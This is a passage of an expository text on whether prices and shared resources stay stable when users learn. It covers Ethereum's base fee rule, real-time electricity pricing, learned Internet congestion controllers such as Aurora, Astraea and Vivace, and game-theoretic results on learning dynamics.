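Some operators avoid periodic retuning by letting a price respond to every change in load. Ethereum is a large working example. It is a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together, and it adds a new block of transactions about every 12 seconds. Gas measures the computing work that each transaction requires, and a block can hold only a limited amount of it.

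Since August 2021 users have paid a base fee per unit of gas, which Ethereum adjusts after each block. The target is half the maximum block size:

new fee = old fee × [1 + (gas used − target) / (8 × target)]

A full block therefore raises the fee by 12.5% and an empty one lowers it by 12.5%. Other blockchains, including Arbitrum, Base and Avalanche, use variants of this rule, according to *The Economic Security of Exponential EIP-1559* (Berger, Felten and Fritsch, 2026).

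To find out when the fee is stable, suppose it starts a small fraction δ above the balance, where demand equals the target. Let h be the elasticity of demand there, meaning that a 1% higher fee reduces demand by h%. Gas use is then below the target by a fraction hδ, and the rule lowers the fee by hδ/8. The deviation that remains is about δ − hδ/8, which gives the multiplier

1 − h/8

The fee overshoots the balance when h is above 8, and the balance is unstable when h is above 16. If the step is d instead of 1/8, the balance is unstable when h is above 2/d.

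An elasticity of 16 is extreme for most goods, but demand can be that elastic when a fee changes every 12 seconds and many users are willing to pay about the same amount. They all drop out when the fee rises above that level and return when it falls below it. *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which 3,000 users want to use each block, which has room for 1,000. Their maximum fees are spread evenly between 200 and 230. The fee balances at 225, where 500 users remain. The elasticity there is 45, so the multiplier is about −4.6. A single 12.5% step is about 28 at that fee, almost the whole range of what users will pay. The fee keeps jumping across the range, and blocks swing between full and empty.

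Leonardos and colleagues proved that the fee always moves towards the balanced fee and ends up within 12.5% of it, but may never settle. For demand equal to one full block, they gave a step size below which the fee converges from any starting point. At Ethereum's step of 1/8, if the maximum fees users will pay are spread evenly over a range, that range must be at least about 14% of the balanced fee to guarantee this convergence. The multiplier test, which considers only small deviations, gives a minimum of 12.5%.

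They also proved that for every step size, however small, some distribution of what users will pay makes the fee chaotic in Li and Yorke's sense. When the amounts users would pay were spread evenly between 200 and 220, the system had a three-round cycle, which implies chaos, at demand of five times the maximum block size, but had no such cycle at twice that size. The users in this model follow a fixed rule and don't learn, so the oscillation comes from the fee formula and the similarity of the users.

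### What happened on Ethereum

In *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon*, Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) examined the first weeks of the new fee. During one calm stretch of 450 blocks, the base fee stayed between 25 and 35 gwei, a small unit of Ethereum's currency, while blocks swung between empty and full. Of about 115,000 blocks, 24.4% were more than 95% full.

This matches the predicted pattern of a narrow fee range and wide swings in block size, but the fee rule was probably not the only cause. In 2021 miners found blocks at random intervals, so more transactions built up before some blocks than before others. Even with a constant fee and a steady flow of transactions, about 15% of blocks would have been more than 95% full. Ethereum has since stopped using mining and now schedules blocks at fixed 12-second intervals, which removes most of the variation in timing.

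Simulations by Reijsbergen and colleagues give better evidence that step size matters. With random demand fitted to the network's data, 18.6% of blocks were nearly full at half the actual step of 12.5%, 23.2% at the actual step and 26.4% at double. A rule that reduced its own step when recent blocks averaged close to the target lowered the share of nearly full blocks to 4.7%.

A fee that can only change in small steps adjusts too slowly when demand jumps. On 14 August 2021, the average price that users offered rose from 41 to 1,360 gwei within two blocks as buyers rushed to purchase a new set of digital collectibles. A fee that rises by at most 12.5% per block would need 30 full blocks to rise that much. In the meantime, users had to outbid one another for space, as they did under the old system.

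As with the two routes, the average does not show how much use swings from block to block. *On the Welfare of EIP-1559 with Patient Bidders* (2025) proves that a fee rule of this kind keeps the average block close to its target size, because a long run of excess use would push the fee above what anyone would pay.

Blocks in the 2021 data averaged 52.3% of the maximum, slightly above the intended 50%. The fee formula can account for this. A full block followed by an empty one multiplies the fee by 1.125 × 0.875, or 0.984, so the fee stays level only if there are somewhat more full blocks than empty ones. If all blocks were either full or empty, the average would be 53.1%. An operator who knew this could detect large swings from the small excess in the average alone.

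### Would learning users destabilise the fee?

The answer depends on how learning changes h, which is hard to measure. *Price Elasticity of Gas Demand on L1 and L2* (Anchuri and Mamageishvili, 2026) found that a 10% higher fee reduced gas use by only 0.06% on Ethereum in 2025, and by 0.36% on Arbitrum between October 2025 and April 2026. These small figures do not measure h, so they do not rule out instability. The study used hourly data and held the number of transactions constant, so it captured how users economise on gas within their transactions. It did not capture users sending fewer transactions or waiting for a later block when fees are high, which are the responses that matter most for stability.

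The study found that Ethereum accounts that were active almost all the time showed no clear response to the fee, while those that tended to avoid expensive periods responded more. A population with many users who are insensitive to the fee has a lower elasticity, which steadies the fee.

Learning could make users more alike in the most they will pay, because many may adopt similar programs that estimate a fair fee and wait for it. Suppose demand equals one full block and the most users will pay is spread evenly over a range equal to 20% of the balanced fee. The elasticity is then 10 and the multiplier −0.25. Halving the range doubles the elasticity to 20 and changes the multiplier to −1.5, which makes the balance unstable. This is an inference from the formula, and none of these studies observed learning users becoming more alike and raising the elasticity. Programs that learned different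 waiting strategies could lower it.

Demand also builds up while transactions wait. In simulations by Leonardos and colleagues, periods of strong fluctuation were more common when the network kept transactions whose fee limit was too low and let them enter a later block once the fee fell. A program that learned to leave its transactions waiting would add to this effect.

A large user could also exploit how slowly the rule adjusts the fee. Berger and colleagues worked out the cheapest way to use a given amount of gas over a fixed period under an exponential version of the rule. Except in extreme cases, the user waits for the fee to fall to its minimum, then uses exactly the target amount in each block for as long as possible, and fills the last blocks completely. At Ethereum's rate of adjustment, filling five blocks in a row at the end costs on average only 30% more per unit than the minimum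 fee, but it leaves the next user facing a fee 87% above the minimum.

A learning agent might find this strategy by trial and error, although nobody in the study tested one. Berger and colleagues instead propose choosing the target and the rate of adjustment so that even this cheapest strategy would cost more than anyone could plausibly spend. Their approach has the advantage of not requiring an estimate of how users responded to past fees. It does require a reliable estimate of how much money a determined user could raise, and it limits total use over the period without preventing short bursts.

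### Real-time electricity prices

Electricity prices can create the same kind of feedback with a much lower threshold. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) examines what happens when suppliers pass changing wholesale prices directly on to consumers. The grid operator has to match supply to demand without knowing in advance how consumers will react to a price.

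In the simplest version, the operator sets the next price so that producers will supply what consumers used at the last one. Let h be the elasticity of demand and a the elasticity of supply, so that a 1% higher price brings forth a% more electricity. If the price is 1% above the balance, demand is h% too low. To reduce supply by h%, the operator has to set the next price h/a per cent below the balance. The multiplier is therefore

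−h/a

and the balance is unstable when demand is more elastic than supply. Roozbehani and colleagues derived a limit on price volatility from a more general version of this ratio, and found that the system may become unstable once the ratio exceeds 1.

Ethereum's fee moves by only an eighth of the relative excess in demand, so it can stay stable with much more elastic users. The electricity price moves all the way to the level that would have suited the last period. If supply has an elasticity of 0.5, raising the elasticity of demand from 0.1 to 0.6 changes the multiplier from −0.2 to −1.2. Roozbehani and colleagues expected batteries and devices that respond to prices to make demand more elastic. A fixed rule that charges a car whenever power is cheap has this effect without any learning. Devices that learn could raise the elasticity further after installation if they found better ways to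 shift their use.

A trial with few households can fail to reveal the problem. Suppose households with automated devices have an elasticity of 1, other consumers do not react to the real-time price, and supply has an elasticity of 0.4. If the automated households account for 5% of demand, the multiplier is −0.125 and disturbances die out quickly. At 40% it reaches −1, and at 60% it is −1.5, which makes the price unstable.

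These thresholds come from models in which consumers respond to prices in a fixed way. The energy-reserve experiment with language models does not test the thresholds, because its agents faced no changing price. To predict whether learning devices would destabilise a real grid, an operator would need to know how quickly the devices change their response to prices and how many react to the same price at once.

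## Internet congestion control as a measured case

Researchers have tested learning programs more directly on network links than on power grids or fee markets. They have run learned congestion controllers, which decide how fast each computer sends data, on links shared with each other and with the fixed rules the Internet already uses, and measured how much of the link's capacity each one got.

### Many senders and no allocator

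A single link can carry data for thousands of senders. It has a fixed capacity and a buffer, which stores packets that arrive faster than the link can forward them. When the buffer is full, the link drops further packets. No central program assigns rates, and senders don't bid for capacity as they would under Kelly's proportional rule. The senders change only their rates and keep their route, unlike the ARPANET nodes that moved traffic back and forth between links.

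A sender isn't told the link's capacity or how many others are using it. It has only the receiver's acknowledgements, which show which packets arrived and how long the round trip took. If a link drops packets, the senders themselves have to slow down.

### Why the shares become equal

In *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, Chiu and Jain (1989) worked out which rules for raising and lowering sending rates lead to equal shares. In their model, the link sends all users the same one-bit signal, "overloaded" or "underloaded", and all users react at the same time. Under additive increase with multiplicative decrease, each user adds a fixed amount to its rate when the signal is "underloaded" and multiplies its rate by a fraction, such as one half, when the signal is "overloaded".

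Suppose two senders share a link of 10 units at rates of 8 and 2. At the next overload signal they halve their rates to 4 and 1, which halves the gap from 6 to 3. They then add equal amounts, which leaves the gap unchanged, until the link is full again at 6.5 and 3.5. Each full round therefore halves the gap, and after another round the rates are 5.75 and 4.25.

Other combinations would leave the rates unequal. If the senders subtracted equal amounts instead of halving, the gap would stay at 6. If they halved their rates but then raised them by equal percentages, the first would always have four times the rate of the second. Chiu and Jain proved that a linear rule that uses only the one-bit signal needs a multiplicative decrease and an increase with an additive part.

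The total rate never settles, because it falls to 5 after each overload and climbs back to 10. This is a limit cycle produced by a fixed rule, and designers accept it so that they can use such a simple signal. Larger steps bring the total to its target sooner but widen the swings around it.

To measure how equal the shares are, Chiu and Jain used what researchers now call Jain's fairness index. For n users with rates x₁ to xₙ, it is

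J = (sum of the rates)² / (n × sum of the squared rates)

The index is 1 if all rates are equal and 1/n if one user has everything, so two users can never score below 0.5. In the example it rises quickly:

| Overload | First sender | Second sender | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 5.75 | 4.25 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 5.375 | 4.625 | 0.99 |

High scores can hide large differences. When one of two users has twice the rate of the other, the index is still 0.90.

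### Senders that change the rule

The shares become equal only if all senders respond in the same way. Suppose the first sender cuts its rate by only 10% at each overload while the second still halves its rate. If they start at 5 units each, they reach 6 and 4 at the next overload, 6.7 and 3.3 at the one after, and eventually settle near 8.3 and 1.7. The second sender loses two-thirds of its share because it keeps following the rule when the first does not.

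A sender can also get a larger share without changing the rule, by opening more connections. If it opens four and its rival opens one, it gets four-fifths of the link, because the rule divides capacity equally among connections, regardless of who opened them.

Even senders with identical rules may end up with unequal shares. Chiu and Jain note that they cannot guarantee convergence if feedback reaches some users much later or less often than others.

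*Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (Akella, Seshan and colleagues, 2002) examines what would happen if every sender changed its response to congestion to maximise its own throughput. It uses analysis and simulation to find the Nash equilibria of this game for several versions of TCP, the Internet's main protocol for reliable data transfer. The equilibria were reasonably efficient when senders used the older Reno method of recovering from losses and routers dropped packets only when their buffers were full. They were very inefficient when senders used newer methods such as SACK, in which the receiver reports which packets have arrived.

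A likely reason is that Reno recovers poorly from several losses at once and often has to stop sending until a timer runs out, so a sender that pushes too hard reduces its own throughput. SACK removes much of this penalty, so better loss recovery also weakened an unintended deterrent to aggressive sending.

Akella and colleagues found that a simple change to routers, based on a method called CHOKe, could restore efficiency. CHOKe compares each arriving packet with one picked at random from the queue and drops both if they belong to the same flow, a stream of packets from one sender to one receiver. Flows that fill the queue therefore lose the most packets.

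The senders' settings came from a calculation, not from learning. But a learning controller rewarded only for its own throughput could find similar settings by trial and error.

### Aurora, a controller trained alone

Aurora, which Jay and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the hand-written rule with a small neural network. *Fair-Aurora* (Mbrice and Liu, 2026) details Aurora's design. Aurora divides time into short intervals and computes three numbers for each: how fast the delay is changing, how the delay compares with the lowest seen so far, and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. The network takes these numbers for the last ten intervals and outputs a value between −1 and 1. A value of 1 raises the sending rate by 2.5%, and a value of −1 lowers it by about 2.4%.

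In training, the reward for each interval is

10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of packets sent. Training takes place on simulated links that carry 100 to 500 packets a second, with random losses of up to 5%, and Aurora always has the link to itself. The policy is then frozen.

This reward gives no weight to other users. If a flow could take 100 packets a second from a rival by accepting an extra 0.1 seconds of delay and 10% more loss, it would gain 1,000 points of reward and lose only 300. Aurora has no rivals during training, so it cannot learn this particular trade, but it also never learns to leave room for other flows. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an attempt to train Aurora not to hog bandwidth, and reports that Aurora's creators had asked whether it could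 learn to work well alongside other protocols.

In *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024) ran several Aurora flows on an emulated link of 80 megabits per second (Mbps). Aurora was so aggressive that competing flows got no share of the link. They also tested several controllers against Cubic, a standard version of TCP that cuts its rate when packets are lost. Aurora was among the least fair to Cubic, and the worst of the controllers took 10 to 60 times the throughput of an average Cubic flow.

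Mbrice and Liu retrained Aurora for a university course project and found much less unfairness between Aurora flows. They let one flow use a simulated link alone before a second joined. Jain's index averaged 0.90 over 50 runs, about what a two-to-one split would give. The worst run had an index of 0.67, equivalent to a split of more than five to one. They contrast their average with a score below 0.5 that they attribute to Liao and colleagues. But Jain's index for two flows cannot fall below 0.5, and Liao and colleagues give no Jain's index for Aurora.

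Link speed may explain part of the difference. Mbrice and Liu's flows together carried about 3.5 Mbps, or roughly 300 full-size packets a second, which is within Aurora's training range. An 80 Mbps link carries about 6,700 packets a second, more than 13 times as many as the fastest link in training.

Against Cubic, the retrained Aurora took 9.5 times as much throughput. Mbrice and Liu then tried three ways to make it fairer, and tested each modified version against an unmodified Aurora flow and, in most cases, against Cubic:

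| Change to Aurora | Jain's index with unmodified Aurora | Throughput as a multiple of Cubic's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 9.5 |
| Penalty for exceeding a fair share, weight 2 | 0.88 | 13.0 |
| Same penalty, weight 5 | 0.64 | Not tested |
| Two extra inputs about competing flows | 0.86 | 11.4 |
| Loss penalty four times as large | 0.87 | 5.2 |

None of the changes beat the original score of 0.90. With the strongest fairness penalty, the modified flow used 3.1 Mbps and the competing flow got 0.4 Mbps. Mbrice and Liu suggest that this version had learned to take bandwidth early, before the other flow started and the penalty applied.

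The index also doesn't show which flow gets more. The modified flow got more than its rival with the fairness penalty at weight 2 (2.3 against 1.3 Mbps) and less with the larger loss penalty (1.3 against 2.2 Mbps), but the index was almost the same in both cases.

These results are weak evidence about how to fix Aurora. The simulator reduces the network to a single queue, and Mbrice and Liu trained each version from only one random seed, so small differences between scores may be due to chance. The comparison also favours the original, because it was the only version that competed with a copy of itself. Two flows that both had the fairness penalty might share the link better than one flow with the penalty and one without it.

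### Astraea, a controller trained in company

Liao and colleagues designed their own controller, Astraea, to learn fairness directly. They trained two to five flows at a time on a shared link, all using the same policy. The reward counted total throughput, delay and loss, and subtracted a penalty for unequal or unsteady rates. They based the penalty on the spread of the flows' rates instead of Jain's index, which hardly changes when shares are nearly equal. For example, if two flows on a 100 Mbps link get 60 and 40 Mbps, the index is only 0.04 below its maximum of 1.

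As in the central training described earlier, the flows needed shared information only while they were learning. The trained policy accepts more delay when its flow is slow than when it is fast. Flows on the same link share a queue, so the same delay can make a fast flow slow down while letting a slow one speed up, which brings their rates closer together. In Liao and colleagues' own tests, flows that all used Astraea had an average Jain's index of 0.991.

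The researchers froze the policy before use. They argue that if every computer kept training its own copy, the copies could drift apart and share bandwidth unfairly in unpredictable ways. The computers would also lack the central information used in the original training. The researchers suggest that a network administrator could retrain the policy from time to time and send the same new version to every computer.

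### Vivace, a learner with a convergence guarantee

PCC Vivace keeps learning while it is in use. As Dong, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *PCC Vivace*, describe it, the sender computes a score for each short interval from its rate, its losses and the change in its delay. It tries rates slightly above and slightly below its current one, then moves towards the better score, taking a larger step if the scores differ more. With the settings that Liao and colleagues report, the score for a sending rate x is

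x^0.9 − 900 × x × (rate at which the round-trip time is rising) − 11.25 × x × (share of packets lost)

The exponent of 0.9 means that a sender gains less from extra bandwidth when it already has a lot. Senders that see the same losses and delays face the same penalty per unit of rate. A faster sender therefore stops benefiting from speeding up before a slower one does.

Dong and colleagues proved that any number of senders converge to equal rates if they all use Vivace with the same scoring function and share a single bottleneck link that forwards packets in the order they arrive. The proof concerns a theoretical model of the controller that leaves out much of the noise in real measurements.

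In the model, Vivace's senders converge because they combine learning that guarantees low regret in the long run with a suitable scoring function. The guarantee alone is not enough, since the algorithm of the route choosers who swung from one road to the other had it too.

Senders that use different scoring functions get different shares, and Dong and colleagues propose that network managers use this to divide capacity. With a simpler score that penalises only loss, two senders each get half the link if both have a penalty weight of 2. If the weights are 1.25 and 5, the senders get 80% and 20% respectively.

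A selfish owner could use the same setting to take more of the link. Suppose two senders each have a weight of 2, and one lowers its weight to 1.25. At the calculated new equilibrium, that sender gets 64% of the link, and both lose about 9% of their packets. Both still learn as the designers intended, but with different goals.

### Six controllers on the same links

The most detailed comparison is by Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*. They ran 6,270 flows over 404 hours on an emulated network, with six controllers: Astraea, Vivace, Cubic, BBRv3, Orca and Sage. Cubic and BBRv3 follow rules written by people, and BBRv3 sets its rate from estimates of the link's capacity and its delay when empty. Orca adds a frozen learned policy to Cubic, and Sage is a frozen policy trained on recordings of existing controllers. Mazilu and colleagues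 left out Aurora because it had done badly in their earlier study.

In the main tests, two flows shared a 100 Mbps link. The second flow started 500 round trips after the first, and the researchers compared the flows' throughput over the last 500 round trips of the test. They varied the round-trip time from 20 to 200 milliseconds and ran each test five times.

They also used three buffer sizes, which they set at 0.2, 1 and 4 times the amount of data in transit when the link is just full. With a round-trip time of 80 ms, that amount is 1 megabyte. The table calls these buffers small, medium and large:

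| Controller | Two flows with equal round-trip times | Two flows with unequal round-trip times | Against Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic (fixed rule) | Fair, but less so with large buffers | Unfair, especially with small buffers | – |
| BBRv3 (fixed rule) | Fair, except with large buffers | Least fair with medium buffers | Took most of the link with small and medium buffers |
| Orca (frozen policy with Cubic) | One flow got over twice as much with medium buffers | Very unfair with medium and large buffers | Took most of the link with small buffers |
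| Sage (frozen policy) | Mostly fair, less so with small buffers | Fairer than Cubic up to about 100 ms | Got little with medium and large buffers |
| Astraea (frozen policy) | Fair up to 140 ms, less so above | Fairest of the six | Got less as buffers grew |
| Vivace (online learner) | Fair, but no better than Cubic | Unfair | Got less than Cubic |

Learning did bring some advantages. Astraea shared the link almost equally even when one flow's round trip took ten times as long as the other's, a case that Cubic handles badly. Liao and colleagues had trained it on different round-trip times. Sage and Astraea also kept queues short, while Cubic and BBRv3 tended to fill large buffers and delay everyone's packets.

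However, Astraea's fairness depended on its training conditions. Liao and colleagues had trained it on round-trip times of 10 to 140 ms. When four flows with a 200 ms round-trip time joined the link one after another, their rates settled quickly, but the first flow kept far more than its share. A test that checked only whether rates were steady would have missed this unfairness.

Mazilu and colleagues also question the near-perfect fairness in the original tests of Astraea. They found that some flows did not reach equal shares even with a round-trip time of 20 ms. The configuration files that Liao and colleagues published turn on fair queueing, in which the link itself divides its capacity among flows. Mazilu and colleagues believe, but are not certain, that this explains the difference. If they are right, part of the 0.991 score comes from the link rather than from Astraea.

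The frozen policies also did badly when the network changed. In a single-flow test, the experimenters changed the capacity and round-trip time every ten seconds. Astraea used less than half of the available capacity, while Cubic did best. Astraea compares the current delay with the shortest delay it has measured, so when the path becomes longer, it slows down as if there were congestion.

### Mismatched rules or continued learning?

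Most of the unfairness in these tests came from frozen policies or fixed rules, so learning during use cannot have caused it. Orca flows starved Cubic flows when buffers were small, because Orca kept sending at a high rate through losses that made Cubic slow down. BBRv3, which has no learned component, also took most of the link from Cubic. Both cases resemble the sender that cuts its rate by 10% while its rival cuts its own by half.

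A mismatch of this kind can depend on details that an operator might overlook, such as which flow starts first. When Orca and Cubic shared a link with a medium buffer, Orca took nearly all the capacity if it started first, but the two shared it fairly if Cubic started first. Orca sets its rate partly from the highest capacity and shortest delay it has observed, and it cannot observe either on a link that is already full. Orca's policy was the same in both tests, so an operator could find this problem before deployment by testing both starting orders.

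The evidence about online learning comes from Vivace and broadly fits the conditions of the proof. Two Vivace flows with equal round-trip times shared well on most links. When the times were unequal, the flow with the shorter round trip dominated. Mazilu and colleagues think this happens because Vivace bases the length of its intervals on the round-trip time, which lets the flow with the shorter time adjust its rate more often. Two copies of the same learner can therefore get unequal shares because one learns faster. Vivace got too small a share against Cubic, which the proof does not cover, because Vivace slowed down to reduce delay while Cubic refilled the buffer.

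Liao and colleagues also found that Vivace's step size, which works much like a learning rate, affects its stability. On a link with a round-trip time of 120 ms, three Vivace flows barely reached equal shares before the test ended, but with a larger step size they converged quickly. When the round-trip time was 12 ms, the same larger step made the rates so unstable that they hardly converged. A setting that works in one network can therefore fail in another, even when every sender uses it.

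Vivace is a limited online learner, because only its sending rate changes while its scoring function and method of adjustment stay fixed. The drift that Liao and colleagues worry about would require computers to keep retraining their whole policies, and neither they nor Mazilu and colleagues tested that. Newer designs learn more during use. Mutant, for example, learns which of several existing controllers to run at any moment, but the comparison did not include it.

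### Use outside the laboratory

Mazilu and colleagues describe Cubic and BBR as widely deployed and learning-based control as still in its early days. But some learned controllers have reached practical software. The source code of WebRTC, a library that web browsers use for voice and video calls, contains a Vivace controller, and Firefox includes a copy of that code. The Linux networking conference Netdev announced a talk about the difficulties of building Vivace into the Linux kernel. Mazilu and colleagues used a version of Vivace that runs outside the kernel because the kernel version gave inconsistent results.

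The presence of code in a browser does not show that the browser uses the code, or how much traffic the code controls. The measurements of unfairness come from emulated and simulated links. Liao and colleagues tested Astraea on real Internet paths, but they ran one flow at a time and measured only speed and delay, so their tests don't show how other traffic on the same paths fared.

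## What keeps a scheme stable when its users learn

Astraea and Vivace share a link fairly when every flow uses the same controller and the network resembles the one the controller was designed for. For broad classes of learning rules, two theorems rule out the better solution of a rule that settles at equilibrium in any scheme, whatever the other users want.

### Why no learning rule settles in every game

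Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied agents that know their own payoffs and see everyone's current strategies, but don't know anyone else's payoffs. They call such learning uncoupled, and one would expect it of programs with different owners. They proved that no uncoupled rule leads to equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. The theorem covers rules that adjust strategies smoothly and respond only to current strategies. It doesn't assume that agents try to increase their payoffs, so a cleverer rule of the same kind would also fail in some games.

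One proof uses a three-player game. Suppose companies A, B and C each send jobs to one of two servers. A wants to avoid B's server, B wants to avoid C's, and C wants to avoid A's. In the only equilibrium, each company picks each server with probability one half.

Suppose C's payoffs change slightly, so that avoiding A is worth a little more on one server than on the other. C is then indifferent between the servers only if A uses server 1 with a slightly different probability, say 52%. The new equilibrium has A at 52% and the others at 50%, and a successful learning rule must keep A there. But A can't see C's payoffs, and its own are the same in both games, so in the original game A must also stay at 52% when the others are at 50%. The same is true of any other probability near 50%, so A's rule doesn't directly return A to 50% when it drifts. B and C have the same problem.

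When agents adjust continuously, each independent deviation from the balance has a growth rate, and the balance is stable if all these rates are negative. The rates add up to the sum of the agents' direct effects on their own deviations. All three effects are zero here, so the rates add up to zero and can't all be negative.

Uncoupled rules can succeed in special families of games, including two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and two-player games with a potential function. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that an agent who knows a game belongs to such a family knows something about the others' payoffs. A driver who knows that everyone dislikes traffic has this kind of information, and so is in a better position than company A.

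Randomness and memory also help. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, a later paper by Hart and Mas-Colell, showed that agents who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can almost surely reach an equilibrium in which no agent randomises, if the game has one. But this search can be slow. If ten agents with two options each tried combinations at random, they would need about 1,000 rounds on average to find the only equilibrium, and thirty agents would need about a billion.

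Agents may fail to settle at an equilibrium even if they know one another's payoffs. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some games, every continuous learning rule without randomness or memory, including those that use everyone's payoffs, has starting points from which the agents cycle, come to rest outside equilibrium, or leave an equilibrium.

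The proof uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the equilibria form a closed, six-sided loop, while the set of all possible strategies has no hole. If every starting point flowed to the loop and stayed there, the learning rule would shrink a solid shape onto a ring. A continuous motion cannot do this without tearing the shape, so some starting points must stay away from the loop.

Such games are unusual, because a small change in payoffs typically breaks the loop into separate equilibria. For other games, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that works, which is to calculate one equilibrium and move straight towards it. However, nobody knows a way to calculate an equilibrium that is fast in all games. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that easily computed rules cannot reach equilibrium in every game unless a whole class of apparently hard problems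 turns out to be easy.

Milionis and colleagues also extended their theorem to approximate equilibria, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount by changing its choice. The result holds for amounts up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and it covers a range of similar games. However, it excludes only learning rules whose long-run states are all the approximate equilibria and no other states. A rule that always reached one exact equilibrium would also fail to meet this condition, although a designer would be happy with it.

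Both theorems are about learning rules that must work in every game. A designer only needs learning to work in the game the scheme creates, and can choose a scheme with a potential function, as in route choice. The designer must still keep the agents from overshooting.

### What low regret guarantees

When agents' average regret shrinks to zero, their combined play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, as happens with the bidders under Kelly's rule. This equilibrium is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium, but it can still limit how much the scheme's performance suffers.

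Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, explains when it does. Take the current choices and the best possible ones. Imagine that each agent in turn switches alone to its place in the best arrangement while the others keep their current choices, and add up the costs these agents would pay. A game is smooth if, for any current choices, this sum is at most

λ × (best total cost) + μ × (current total cost)

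for two fixed numbers λ and μ, with μ below 1. In the earlier example of ten drivers split seven to three between two roads, the total cost is 58, and an even split would cost 50. Two of the seven would have to move, and each would pay 4 after moving alone. The other eight would keep paying their current delays, so the sum is 52.

Agents with low regret do almost as well on average as they would by always keeping to their place in the best arrangement. If R is the sum of their average regrets, the smoothness condition gives

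average total cost ≤ (λ × best total cost + R) / (1 − μ)

In congestion games where each resource's cost is a straight-line function of its load, λ is 5/3 and μ is 1/3. Once regret has vanished, the average cost is therefore at most 2.5 times the best possible. *Learning in Games* (2016) gives a limit of about 1.33 when there are very many small users. It also gives a ratio of 1.58 for a first-price auction of one item, so learning bidders achieve at least 63% of the maximum total value.

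These guarantees hold even if play never settles, but they limit only the average. If average delay can be at most 2.5 times the best possible, a network whose best average is 10 seconds could average 25. The limit would be met whether users waited 25 seconds every round or 5 seconds in one round and 45 in the next. The peaks matter more than the average for a link that drops packets or a transformer that overheats.

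The guarantees also require regret to become small, which may not happen with a fixed learning rate. Chotibut and colleagues proved that in the two-route model, average regret approaches the total demand multiplied by the variance of the traffic share. In the earlier run with a = 12, regret was about 43 per user and the best average cost was 58.5, so the limit becomes (58.5 + 43)/0.75, or about 135. No user's cost could exceed 117 even if everyone took the same route, so the limit adds no information.

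In this model, regret near zero would also mean that the swings had nearly disappeared, but this is not true of games in general. Milionis and colleagues cite proofs that play can cycle or be chaotic even when guarantees on averages hold.

### Making agents forget

One change to the agents is to give old experience less weight. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games*, added this to the two-route model. Before each update, agents shrink the logarithm of their odds by a fraction σ, which ranges from 0 for perfect memory to 1 for agents that remember only the last round. If x̄ is the share on route 1 at the balance, the multiplier is

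1 − σ − a x̄(1 − x̄)

where a again combines demand and learning rate. The balance is stable as long as a x̄(1 − x̄) is below 2 − σ. Greater memory loss therefore makes the balance unstable sooner, but it also makes chaos less likely:

| Memory loss σ | Threshold for a at an even split | Equilibrium shares on route 1 for which a large a gives a two-round cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 50% only |
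| 0.25 | 7 | 43% to 57% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 33% to 67% |
| 0.75 | 5 | 20% to 80% |
| 1 | 4 | All |

Outside these ranges, the system becomes chaotic when a is large enough. Forgetting makes chaos less likely because it weakens the accumulated push towards a route, so a single round in the other direction can more often undo it.

A predictable cycle can be just as wasteful as chaos. With σ = 0.5, a = 35 and an equilibrium share of 60%, the share on route 1 alternates between about 1% and almost 100%, and the average cost is about twice the optimum. The average share is close to 50% instead of 60%, so with forgetting, average traffic no longer matches the equilibrium.

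If the balance is stable, the main drawback is that it moves towards an even split. With an equilibrium share of 70%, a = 5 and σ = 0.5, traffic settles at about 64%, which raises the average cost by 1.6%. In return, testing is easier, because Bielawski and colleagues proved that whenever the balance in this model is stable, the system returns to it from any starting split that uses both routes. A successful test with a small disturbance therefore covers large ones too, which was not true of some of the learning rules they had studied before.

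### Making agents explore

More exploration can also steady a system, because agents that choose partly at random respond less sharply to differences in cost. Suppose the users of the two routes are Q-learners that see both costs after each round and ignore future rewards. They have learning rate α and use Boltzmann exploration with temperature T. With the earlier normalisation of costs and demand N, their update has the same form as forgetting, and the multiplier is

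1 − α − (αN/T) × x̄(1 − x̄)

For an even split, the balance is stable if the exploration level T is above αN/(4(2 − α)), where α is the learning rate and N is demand. The exploration needed grows in proportion to demand. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a demand of 234, T must be above about 3.1.

Separate owners have a reason not to cooperate, because each can save a little by exploring less. In the same population, with an equilibrium share of 70% on route 1 and a temperature of 3, the multiplier is about −0.77, so traffic settles with 69% on route 1. The cost is then 48.4 on route 1 and 50.8 on the other route. The average cost is 49.2 because users sometimes explore the worse route. An owner who turned exploration off and always used route 1 would save 1.5%. If everyone halved the temperature to get part of that saving, the multiplier would be about −2.4 and traffic would start to swing.

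Memory settings create a similar conflict. A company whose software forgets quickly can respond sooner to a closed road, but the resulting instability affects everyone. An operator would struggle to enforce a limit on either setting, because it sees users' choices but not the settings behind them.

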